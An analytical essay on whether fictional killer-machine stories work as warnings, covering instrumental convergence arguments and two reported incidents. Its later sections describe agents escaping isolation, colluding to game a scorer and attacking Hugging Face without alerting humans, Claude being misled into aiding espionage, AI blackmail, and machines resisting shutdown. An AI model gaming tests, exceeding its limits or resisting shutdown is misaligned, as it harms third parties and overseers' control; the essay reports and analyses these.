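| Krell machine (*Forbidden Planet*) | Its users' unconscious hatreds | It reads activity in their brains | A filter for harmful wishes | Only by destroying the planet, which takes 24 hours | The Krell die out; later Morbius dies and the planet explodes |
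| Robots (*R.U.R.*) | Human wars and conquests | They serve as soldiers, and their leader reads history | A limit on how many people build and arm | No | One human survives; two robots become human |
| AM | Three governments' world war | The governments build it to run the war | A limit on its growth and weapons | No | AM keeps Ted alive without a mouth |
| M-5 | Its inventor's insecurity | He copies patterns from his own mind | A power cut-off that it can't block | Yes, by an argument about murder | It shuts down after killing a starship's crew |
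| Colossus | Governments' readiness to threaten mass killing | They give it missiles and the job of deterrence | A human veto | No | It rules the world |
| *WarGames* computer | Officials' plans for nuclear war | They have it simulate wars and put it in charge of launches | A way to tell a game from an attack | Yes, by letting it learn that nobody wins | It gives up the game |
| Robot bees ("Hated in the Nation") | A crowd's anger and one man's grudge | He counts the crowd's posts and takes over the bees | Protection against anyone giving them new targets | An attempt to switch them off starts the massacre | 387,036 people die in the massacre |

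### What recurs

In several stories, people hand over great power before they know how the machine will use it. The Krell give their machine to the whole species, Starfleet lets the M-5 command a warship with live weapons, and Forbin activates Colossus irreversibly. A trial with one volunteer might have exposed the fault in the Krell machine, and a trial with dummy weapons would have exposed the fault in the M-5. A trial would have revealed less about Colossus, which behaves as its makers expect until it discovers its Soviet counterpart.

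Removing human delay makes such mistakes harder to correct. The Krell machine acts on a person's rage before the rage can pass, and the officials in *WarGames* replace the missile crews because some of them hesitated. But extra time doesn't help people who won't use it. The managers in *R.U.R.* have ten years to notice what they are doing, and the public in "Hated in the Nation" has until 5 p.m. each day to stop posting.

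Many of the makers also wrongly believe they are safe, but for different reasons. The Krell and Daystrom assume that their own minds are fit to put in charge of a machine, while Domin and the president in *Colossus* think the machine is safe because it has no feelings.

Agreement among the stories is weak evidence about real machines, because writers have to remove the safeguards to get a plot. If somebody tested the machine properly and switched it off at the first sign of trouble, there would be little story to tell. The points the stories agree on are useful mainly as a list of things to check.

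### Aims, knowledge and conscience

The stories differ on whether the machine has aims of its own. The Krell device and the robot bees have none, so controlling what reaches them would be enough to prevent harm. It would not be enough with Radius, AM or Colossus, which have stopped taking orders.

The writers also differ on whether a machine would stop if it knew more. New knowledge stops the *WarGames* computer and the M-5. But Radius has a whole library to read and still wants to be master over people, and Colossus understands its makers well enough to outwit them.

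The orthogonality thesis from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) helps to explain the difference. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. If so, knowledge improves an agent's plans without necessarily improving its goals. The *WarGames* computer was already trying to win, so learning that it couldn't gave it a reason to stop, and the M-5 already believed that murder was wrong. Colossus had no goal that would make it care about what people lost under its rule. An engineer who expects a system to become kinder as it becomes cleverer is therefore assuming that it already has a goal that would give it a reason to be kinder once it knew more.

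### Four questions for an engineer

These lessons suggest questions an engineer can answer before switching a system on, including whose instructions count and which instruction wins in a conflict. The Krell machine obeys anyone's passing impulse, Colossus obeys nobody once it is running, and the bees obey whoever has taken control of them. HAL 9000 has trouble because he obeys too much. *Forget Skynet* (Rojas, 2026) traces the killings in *2001* to two orders, one to give the crew accurate information and the other to conceal the mission's purpose from them. An early screenplay calls this an "incompatible conflict". HAL's makers could have resolved it in advance, for instance by allowing him to decline to answer questions but forbidding him to harm anyone to keep a secret.

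The engineer also has to decide what to filter. Rojas considers the instruction "Get me to the airport as quickly as possible," which any driver would understand to exclude running people over or stealing a car. Nobody could list every unacceptable way to get there. Robby doesn't need a list, because his rule has him judge an order by what it would do. But even a filter for consequences can miss harm that no single order causes. One post with a hashtag kills nobody, so a filter that examined posts one at a time would pass them all, and the check has to come at the point where the count of posts is used to pick a target.

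A third question is what the system may do without approval. If a system takes 5,000 actions in a night and a supervisor needs ten seconds to judge each one, reviewing them all would take almost 14 hours. The supervisor would probably start clicking "yes" without reading well before the end. The engineer therefore has to sort actions in advance by how much harm they could do and whether anyone could undo it. A system that runs a town's water supply might change pump speeds by itself but need permission to change the dose of chlorine. The person who gives permission also needs a source of information separate from the system, as the false attack in *WarGames* shows.

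Finally, someone must be able to shut the system down. People have to be able to reach the switch, which they can't with Colossus, and the machine must not be able to stop them from using it, as the M-5 does. Using the switch must not cause a disaster, as it does with the Krell machine and the bees, and somebody must be able to tell when to use it. These conditions can conflict with the machine's purpose, as they do in *Colossus*. If a machine can do its job only when nobody can stop it, that is a strong reason not to give the job to a machine.

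### Lessons an engineer can't use

An inspector could tell whether an engineer had followed each piece of this advice, which is a fair test of whether a lesson gives guidance. "Makers are arrogant" fails the test as it stands, because arrogant makers will assume it applies to others. But it suggests a usable rule that somebody other than the maker should decide whether a machine is safe. Daystrom, for example, was the wrong person to judge the M-5 because he had built it.

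Ellison's story is the least helpful to engineers, because if all machines loathe people, as Ted says, an engineer can only refuse to build them. Morbius's claim that humanity is unfit for the Krell's power is no better, because he never says what would make it fit. Radius's remark about history looked equally unhelpful until researchers began changing models' training text and found that examples of good conduct made a large difference.

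### Why a dangerous machine needs no hatred

All seven stories begin with human hostility or weakness. A well-known argument about AI risk doesn't depend on either, and it would apply to a machine whose only goal was to play chess.

Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost any advanced AI system would protect itself, resist changes to its goals and try to acquire resources. A chess robot, for example, has a reason to prevent anyone from turning it off, because it could then no longer play. It also has a reason to keep its goal, because it would play less chess if it stopped caring about it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that the robot would benefit from more computing power, and from money for chess books and tutors. The robot has these reasons even though nobody gave it a wish to live or to be rich. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016),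 Omohundro reports that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble following this argument, though some people at his lectures had stood up and screamed.

Bostrom generalised the argument as the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that many intelligent agents will probably pursue survival, unchanged goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources, because these are useful for almost any final goal.

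Even a small goal may not limit the resources an agent takes. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check its count, as long as checking didn't interfere with anything else it cares about. An agent that calculates the decimals of pi might cooperate with people while that helped, then turn on them if it expected to calculate more digits without them. Bostrom notes that people "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a similar case for general readers in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

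Pinker's complaint that frightening stories give machines the psychology of an alpha male doesn't apply to Omohundro's chess robot, which has no such psychology. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that nobody would say people have a drive to file their tax returns, although filing them avoids trouble that would interfere with many other goals.

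If the argument is right, removing human hostility would have saved the Krell, but perhaps not the people in *Colossus*. A computer ordered to prevent war would have a reason to acquire missiles even if it started with none. The M-5 makes the same argument when it tells Kirk that it must survive to protect people. An article in Scientific American applies it to a robot ordered only to fetch coffee, which would still have a reason to disable its off switch.

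### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks the argument from instrumental convergence conflates three claims: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future. The first is easy to accept, but catastrophe follows only if the third is true.

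Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, a machine would need very extreme values to be willing to ruin humanity to gain power. A machine that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but people wouldn't need to fear it.

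Thorstad doubts that language models will have such extreme values, because they understand a lot about morality. He told GPT-4o, an older model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence of what the model understands, but weaker evidence of how a model would act when working by itself. Kutasov and colleagues partly blamed Claude's blackmail on safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversation.

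Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between Thorstad's and Bostrom's. He finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks the claim may predict little, because an observer who doesn't know what an agent wants often can't say which of its options would give it more power. The claim is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

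Tarsney's exception covers the situation in *Colossus*, where a government gives the machine enormous power on its first day. So even someone unconvinced by the general argument has a reason to follow the film's lesson and avoid creating such a situation.

### A campaign with people behind it

A machine with fairly harmless goals can still do harm if people can aim it at a victim. Gibson put this danger first, and there is a well-documented example of it.

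In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity involving Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to break into roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It succeeded in a small number of cases.

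People chose the targets and misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude then did 80% to 90% of it, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. With only 10% to 20% of the work left to them, the same staff could in principle have attacked five to ten times as many targets, assuming each percent of the work would have taken them the same amount of time. So the system amplified what its users could do. But the motive was presumably a government's wish for other people's secrets, which is closer to the rivalry behind Colossus than to Morbius's rage.

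The campaign also shows a weakness in human approval as a safeguard. Claude stopped at several points for a person to review its work and direct it further, but that person was one of the attackers. Approval protects outsiders only if the approver has some duty to them. In this case Anthropic provided the protection. It spent ten days investigating, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations, but some of the attacks had already succeeded.

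All of this comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the lesson it drew from the episode, that security teams should use AI for defence. It admitted that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, which would have wasted some effort for an attacker who trusted everything it reported.

### An attack without malice

There is no sign that any person told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how the attack came about. METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

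OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software, and some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages. Many of them looked for ways to cheat the program that would score their work. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, mostly to try to learn how the scoring worked.

Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. They believed the scorer would check how they got those answers, but METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received perfect scores.

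METR had AI systems read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and label each motive they found. An agent could have several.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared computing resources or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
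| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Neither hatred nor revenge appears on the list. The counts are rough because METR had no time to check the labels carefully. METR also used GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the incident, for its analysis. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the model accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. He also reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they tried to fool the scorer.

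The list partly fits Omohundro's argument, since two-thirds of these agents sought resources or access that might be useful for many purposes. His prediction about self-protection fits less well, because some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the result. Bostrom had allowed for something like this, noting that software that can copy itself may put less value on any particular copy than on keeping its goals. But these agents had different tasks, and some described their help as altruistic. Many also had no clear idea how the attack would help, so they were rather unlike the careful planners in the theory.

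The incident is awkward for Thorstad's argument about moral understanding, published the month before, because recognising a limit rarely stopped the agents. METR found that many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part, but most continued, including one that reasoned that its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. None tried to alert a human.

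Thorstad's distinction between wanting some power and wanting a catastrophic amount of it still holds. Wanting to know how a test is scored is very different from wanting to rule the world, and METR's investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Another investigator calls the incident "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The incident seems a stronger warning about systems that ignore limits to finish a task than about systems that want power for its own sake.

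OpenAI had already seen signs of trouble. Agents had been leaving one another messages in June, and in early July their heavy activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused some tests, worked on the weakness it had found and approved a restart on 7 July. By the next day, agents were exchanging messages again. As in the stories, people gave a system more freedom before they understood how it had used the freedom it already had.

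The agents also decided among themselves whose instructions to follow. They gave one another assignments, and one asked the group for permission to email a researcher for access to some data. Another agent vetoed the plan as manipulative, and the first obeyed. The veto was a real check, but neither agent had the authority to permit an attack. Many of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the following day.

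A test for hostile intent would have found none in most of these agents, and the spies who used Claude hid theirs. A rule like Robby's, based on what an action would do, could in principle have stopped both groups from breaking into other people's computers. OpenAI ran the agents itself, so it was well placed to enforce it, although its attempt to isolate them failed. Anthropic's problem was harder, because security companies break into computers too, with the owners' permission, and a model that helps them has to verify that permission.

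## Whether such stories work as warnings

Engineers today can take good questions from these stories, but that doesn't mean the stories ever worked as warnings. A story works as a warning only if someone takes the danger seriously in time and acts differently as a result.

### The self-preventing prophecy

The novelist David Brin argues in *George Orwell and the Self-Preventing Prophecy* that Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* helped prevent the kind of state it described by alarming millions of readers into resisting it. He calls this a self-preventing prophecy, a prediction that fails because people heed it. His other candidates include *Fail-Safe*, in which a faulty component sends American bombers to attack Moscow, and *Dr. Strangelove*. In *Our Favorite Cliché*, he calls such stories "arguably the most important type of literature".

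Such stories may work as warnings because people avoid many mistakes by picturing the consequences first, and a film lets millions of people picture the same mistake. A film about accidental war may also frighten an official who has read ten reports on the subject without feeling anything.

The theory that such stories work as warnings can explain any outcome, since the author either foresaw a disaster that happened or prevented one that didn't. Brin admits that the effect of these works "can never be proved". He points out that cameras have become cheaper and more common than Orwell imagined without producing Orwell's tyranny, perhaps because forewarned citizens made sure that they could watch the powerful too. But many of these citizens had elections, courts and newspapers before Orwell wrote, which may be enough to explain the outcome.

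A historian can at least look for evidence that a story influenced a decision. Reagan's question about *WarGames* is some evidence, though it is hard to trace the film's influence to the directive he signed.

In December 2018, the Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence published *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a report on stories about AI that draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts. Some of the experts thought that fear had helped people in nuclear energy make safety part of their culture. But the public had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and later news of accidents such as Chernobyl, while an early warning about AI has to work before any such disaster has happened.

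### The Frankenstein complex

Isaac Asimov complained that science fiction kept repeating one plot, in which people create a robot and it destroys them. He blamed the influence of *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.*, and called the fear behind the plot the Frankenstein complex. In 1939 he began writing robot stories to counter it. He argued that a robot is an artefact like any other, and that people add safeguards to dangerous artefacts, such as handles on knives, banisters on stairs and safety valves on pressure cookers.

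On this view, the old plot is useless to an engineer because simply building the machine leads to disaster, so the only lesson is not to build it. *Forbidden Planet* largely avoids this problem. Its robot, Robby, has Asimov's kind of safeguard, and a viewer who compares Robby with the Krell machine can see that the larger machine lacks one.

The experts at the workshops worried that false fears could lead people to refuse useful technology and governments to spend time on unnecessary regulation. Debate about humanoid robots may also draw attention away from problems that are harder to turn into a plot, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy. The experts thought frightening stories dominate partly because conflict holds an audience and partly because studios prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes. Neither reason depends on how likely the danger is. Fictional machines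 also don't have to be frightening. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a friendly robot cat in Japanese fiction.

These are experts' opinions, not measurements, and one of them now looks mistaken. The report says that many popular stories concern things "decades if not centuries away", but less than eight years later, AI agents got out of a test environment and attacked another company's computers. This shows how hard it is to tell a false fear from one that is only premature, though it doesn't make the Terminator realistic.

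Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who studies science fiction, objects that the genre was never about technology. In *Terminator won’t save us* (2018), an article for HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet, she writes that such films are "about us". They use machines to explore domination, outsiders or the wish for a saviour, which requires the machine to be almighty or magical. She argues that real AI is a tool with more ordinary dangers. Police software, for example, can learn from old records and send officers to the same groups of people as before.

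In *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia*, Hermann (2024) gives the example of *Brave New World*. People run the world government in Aldous Huxley's novel, but an AI called Indra runs it in a 2020 television version. If an AI can replace the human rulers so easily, the story is probably about unaccountable power.

Her example suggests testing other stories by replacing the machine with people and seeing what is lost. *Colossus* would lose little, because a general who seized the missiles could make the same threats. The plot of *Forbidden Planet* would no longer work, because no human servant could carry out a wish that his master didn't know he had.

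A story about how human drives get into a machine has to be about people. Hermann worries that the data in police software carries past injustices into future decisions. Her concern is a milder version of Radius's advice to read history, and she could have used *R.U.R.* to explain it.

Heffernan (2023) goes further than Hermann in *Orga is not Mecha*, arguing that literal readings of fiction damage the world and that the idea of AI as a threat to human existence began in fiction. But Heffernan also suggests that AI scientists seduced Stanley Kubrick with the story he told in *2001*. If so, ideas passed from scientists to storytellers as well as the other way, and a fear's appearance in a film doesn't show that it began in fiction.

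### What people already believed

Critics and admirers of these stories both tend to assume that the stories change what people think. Researchers can easily find out what people think about AI, but determining whether a film is the reason is much harder.

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in Britain for *Scary Robots* (2019). The 85% who had heard of AI read eight short descriptions of what it might do, half meant as hopes and half as fears. The table shows the answers for four of the eight descriptions.

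| What AI might do | Had heard this before | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Make people over-reliant on machines and replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Let computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |

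Many people worried about computers taking power, a familiar film plot, but slightly more worried about being replaced. Of the eight scenarios, smarter weapons are the closest to a machine that amplifies human aggression. The researchers had classed them as a hope, yet twice as many people were concerned about them as excited.

Only 14 people mentioned fiction in their answers. Six of them named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, and there were two mentions of *Star Trek*, the closest anyone came to the seven stories. A quarter of those who described AI in their own words mentioned robots, an idea they may have got from films, but nobody asked them what they had watched. Someone may fear AI because they have seen *The Terminator*, or enjoy the film because they already distrust machines. They may also have seen neither the film nor an AI system, only the pictures of the Terminator that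 British newspapers often print beside articles on AI safety.

Fear of AI has also grown for reasons other than films. A later UK government survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, found that the public became more pessimistic as its experience of AI increased. By then a third of people were using chatbots at least monthly, and "scary" was still a common word for how people felt about AI.

People can also know a story without believing it. Hermann, in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Science-Fiction*, cites a 2019 German survey in which 76% of people knew the name of the Terminator. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, studied this difference by interviewing 60 students in Budapest, half before the release of ChatGPT and half after. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, and separately asked what the student expected to happen.

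Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting, including seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." They described bad futures easily, often drawing on a film, while their good futures tended to be vague or consist of better household gadgets. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic. Most thought it exaggerated real problems, and many placed its disasters 100 to 200 years away.

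Vicsek and Pinter point out that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film. If they are right, a famous story that helps people imagine a danger can also make them take it less seriously. Their evidence is suggestive at best, since they interviewed a small group of students in one city and did not show anyone a film.

### What a story changed

To measure a story's effect, researchers have to decide at random who reads or watches it. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young came fairly close in an experiment they published in 2018 and summarised for Good Authority, a political science site for the public. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered this question before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half afterwards. The researchers also varied whether they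 called the weapons "killer robots".

Neither the reminder of films nor the label had a significant effect on people in general. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, but this alone doesn't show that the films caused their opposition. The reminder did make the most devoted viewers more opposed, which is better evidence of an effect because the researchers assigned the reminder at random.

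Carpenter had already argued that campaigners against these weapons were drawing on an existing public fear. However, an argument about need seems to have changed opinion, although mentioning a film did not. *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) found that support rose when people heard that the weapons were necessary.

The experiment exposed people to fiction only by asking them a question about films, which is a much weaker exposure than two hours in a cinema. The sample was also too small to detect a modest effect. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, two groups of 500 have to differ by about six percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant, so the researchers would usually have missed a real effect of three or four points.

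The psychologist Markus Appel and his co-authors tested a stronger exposure to fiction by showing some people a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a different film. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer understanding of humanoid robots afterwards. So a film can change how people think about a technology, but a clearer understanding of robots may make people either more or less afraid of them.

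A newer experiment suggests why a vivid story might not be enough. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people used AI to help them write personalised scenarios meant to make long-term policy risks easier to imagine. The scenarios made both risks studied, one involving satellites and the other science funding, feel closer, but their effect on attitudes was less reliable. The same increase in closeness went with a difference in attitudes about one and a half times as large for satellites as for science funding. The researchers suspect that people had more settled views on funding, since political ideology explained more of what they thought about it.

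If the same holds for AI, stories are most likely to change minds before people have formed opinions, which favours early warnings. Hardly anyone in 1956 can have had a settled opinion about machines that infer wishes, whereas many people in 2026 have opinions about AI. However, an experiment on satellites can't show how the audience of *Forbidden Planet* reacted.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants state their views on AI before and after reading a packet of articles, and one group's articles are about severe, large-scale risks from AI. Researchers could instead show one group *Forbidden Planet* and another a film without machines, then ask both for their views again a month later. They could also ask which safeguards people wanted, because a film that frightened viewers without changing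 what they supported would have failed as a warning.

### Whether to heed the old films

The disagreement continues in recent essays. The American Conservative's *What Masters of Horror Can Teach Us About AI* recommends 1930s horror films such as *Frankenstein* and *The Invisible Man* because "fiction often strikes a nerve mere fact can't hope to hit". It draws the lesson "Don't trust the science" and calls for humility. This is almost exactly the Frankenstein complex that Asimov described, and an engineer couldn't use it. The essay is better on the people involved. It compares the films' scientists, who ignore their colleagues' pleas, with companies that build AI while believing it is immensely risky. Those companies have the power to act.

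*AI and Armageddon*, published in May 2026, blames novels and films for a "moral panic". It treats the fear of lost jobs as overblown but not absurd, and the fear that AI will escape human control as close to paranoia. It concedes that stories about nuclear war may have helped keep the peace, but argues that nuclear weapons exist, while an AI catastrophe is "nothing more than a speculative premise".

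That standard would rule out every early warning, because a warning is early only if the danger has not yet appeared. A more reasonable standard would be whether the author describes a believable way for the danger to arise. Both essays also depend on fiction having a strong effect on the public, whether by alerting people or by frightening them needlessly, but experiments so far haven't shown such an effect.

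### Picking the stories that fit

In the autumn of 2026, Gibson and Rojas each looked for a film that suited current worries about AI. Both rejected *The Terminator*. Gibson chose the Krell from *Forbidden Planet*, and Rojas chose HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Rojas reports that OpenAI named persistence as one cause of the July attack on Hugging Face. Some agents gave up on tasks they apparently couldn't solve, while others, which put in more reasoning effort, tried increasingly risky methods. This only loosely matches HAL, whose trouble comes from two conflicting orders. But a writer with a century of films and novels to choose from can nearly always find a fairly good match.

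Suppose (the numbers are invented) that authors have written 350 stories about dangerous machines, and that each story has a 2% chance of resembling later events by luck. On average, seven will resemble them even if no author foresaw anything, and the chance that none will is less than one in a thousand. If people remember those seven and forget the other 343, their authors will seem to have predicted the future.

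One of the 343 might be Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930), which *AI and Armageddon* describes. A future human species grows enormous living brains, which exterminate nearly all their makers. The brains then decide that their own lack of emotion is a fatal flaw and start designing a replacement. Little of this resembles current AI. People can be just as selective within a single story, for example by comparing the Krell machine to a data centre while ignoring its ability to make a monster out of nothing.

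The remedy is to choose the stories before looking for matches. *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence policy?* (Hudson, Finn and Wylie, 2023) reports an analysis of almost 100 recent works, a much broader sample than seven. Ascher's 1962 survey would suit this purpose even better, because she compiled it when nobody could know which stories would later look prophetic. Someone could count the misses as well as the hits in her list.

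Selection can also hide successes. In *The Self-Preventing Prophecy*, Brin remarks that "no one compiles lists of these narrow escapes". If a story persuaded someone not to build a machine, there would be no accident to remind people of the story. A fair count would have to include forgotten failures and successes, and the successes are much harder to find.

### The seven stories and the three tests

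The three tests reduce the problem a little because they depend on what a story contained and when it appeared, not on how strongly it reminds people of the news. The table shows which danger each story has the best claim to have warned about.

| Story | Danger | Did it come before the evidence? | What someone could have done | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Forbidden Planet* | A machine acts on wishes that its users would disown | Yes | Block wishes according to the harm they would do | Yes |
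| *R.U.R.* | Machines learn violence from human records and from being used as soldiers | Yes | Control what they learn from and the work they do | Narrowly |
| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" | A war computer comes to hate people | Yes | Nothing specific | No |
| "The Ultimate Computer" | A machine stops people from switching it off | Yes | Keep the power cut-off out of its control | Yes |
| *Colossus* | A government gives a machine permanent control of nuclear weapons | Yes | Keep a human veto | Yes |
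| *WarGames* | An exercise looks like an attack, or an intruder gets into a military computer | No | Check warnings by independent means and secure the computers | No |
| "Hated in the Nation" | Online crowds attack individuals, and the state watches everyone | No | Leave facial recognition out of the bees | No |

*Colossus* works most clearly as a warning because it concerns a decision that particular governments can make or refuse, whether to give a computer control of nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese leaders' 2024 statement is an example of refusing. The M-5 story works as a warning because of the computer's force field, not its copied mind, since nobody has yet built a machine that would test the idea of inherited engrams. *Forbidden Planet* works as a warning when read through Hume's idea about wishes, but not when read as a broader claim that people are unfit for great power.

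*R.U.R.* is a harder case. Čapek never settles what caused the revolt, so a reader in 1920 could not have known which cause to remove. But a developer who took Radius seriously would have closely examined what a machine would read before training it, and experiments with language models now suggest that this would have been sensible. Ellison's story fails as a warning because Ted's explanations of AM's hatred point to different remedies.

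*WarGames* came too late to warn of either danger in the table, since NORAD's false alarm of 1979 and the weaknesses that Vessey reported were both older than the film. Its warning against replacing missile crews because they hesitate is more useful, but *Colossus* had already made much the same point. "Hated in the Nation" was also late on both online abuse and surveillance. Its one new danger, a machine that kills whoever the public names, is specific enough, but any designer could see that such a machine is a bad idea without watching the episode.

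Nobody seems to have documented a decision that any of the four passing stories changed. *WarGames* fails, but it is the only one of the seven known to have prompted a president to question his generals. Its lateness probably helped, because by 1983 there were real computers to secure and an agency that wanted the job. Someone who saw *Forbidden Planet* in 1956 had no such machine to fix. Even when AI was already in use, about 62% of people in the British survey disagreed that they could influence how it develops, and one person Cave and colleagues quote asked, "Who is going to ask me?"
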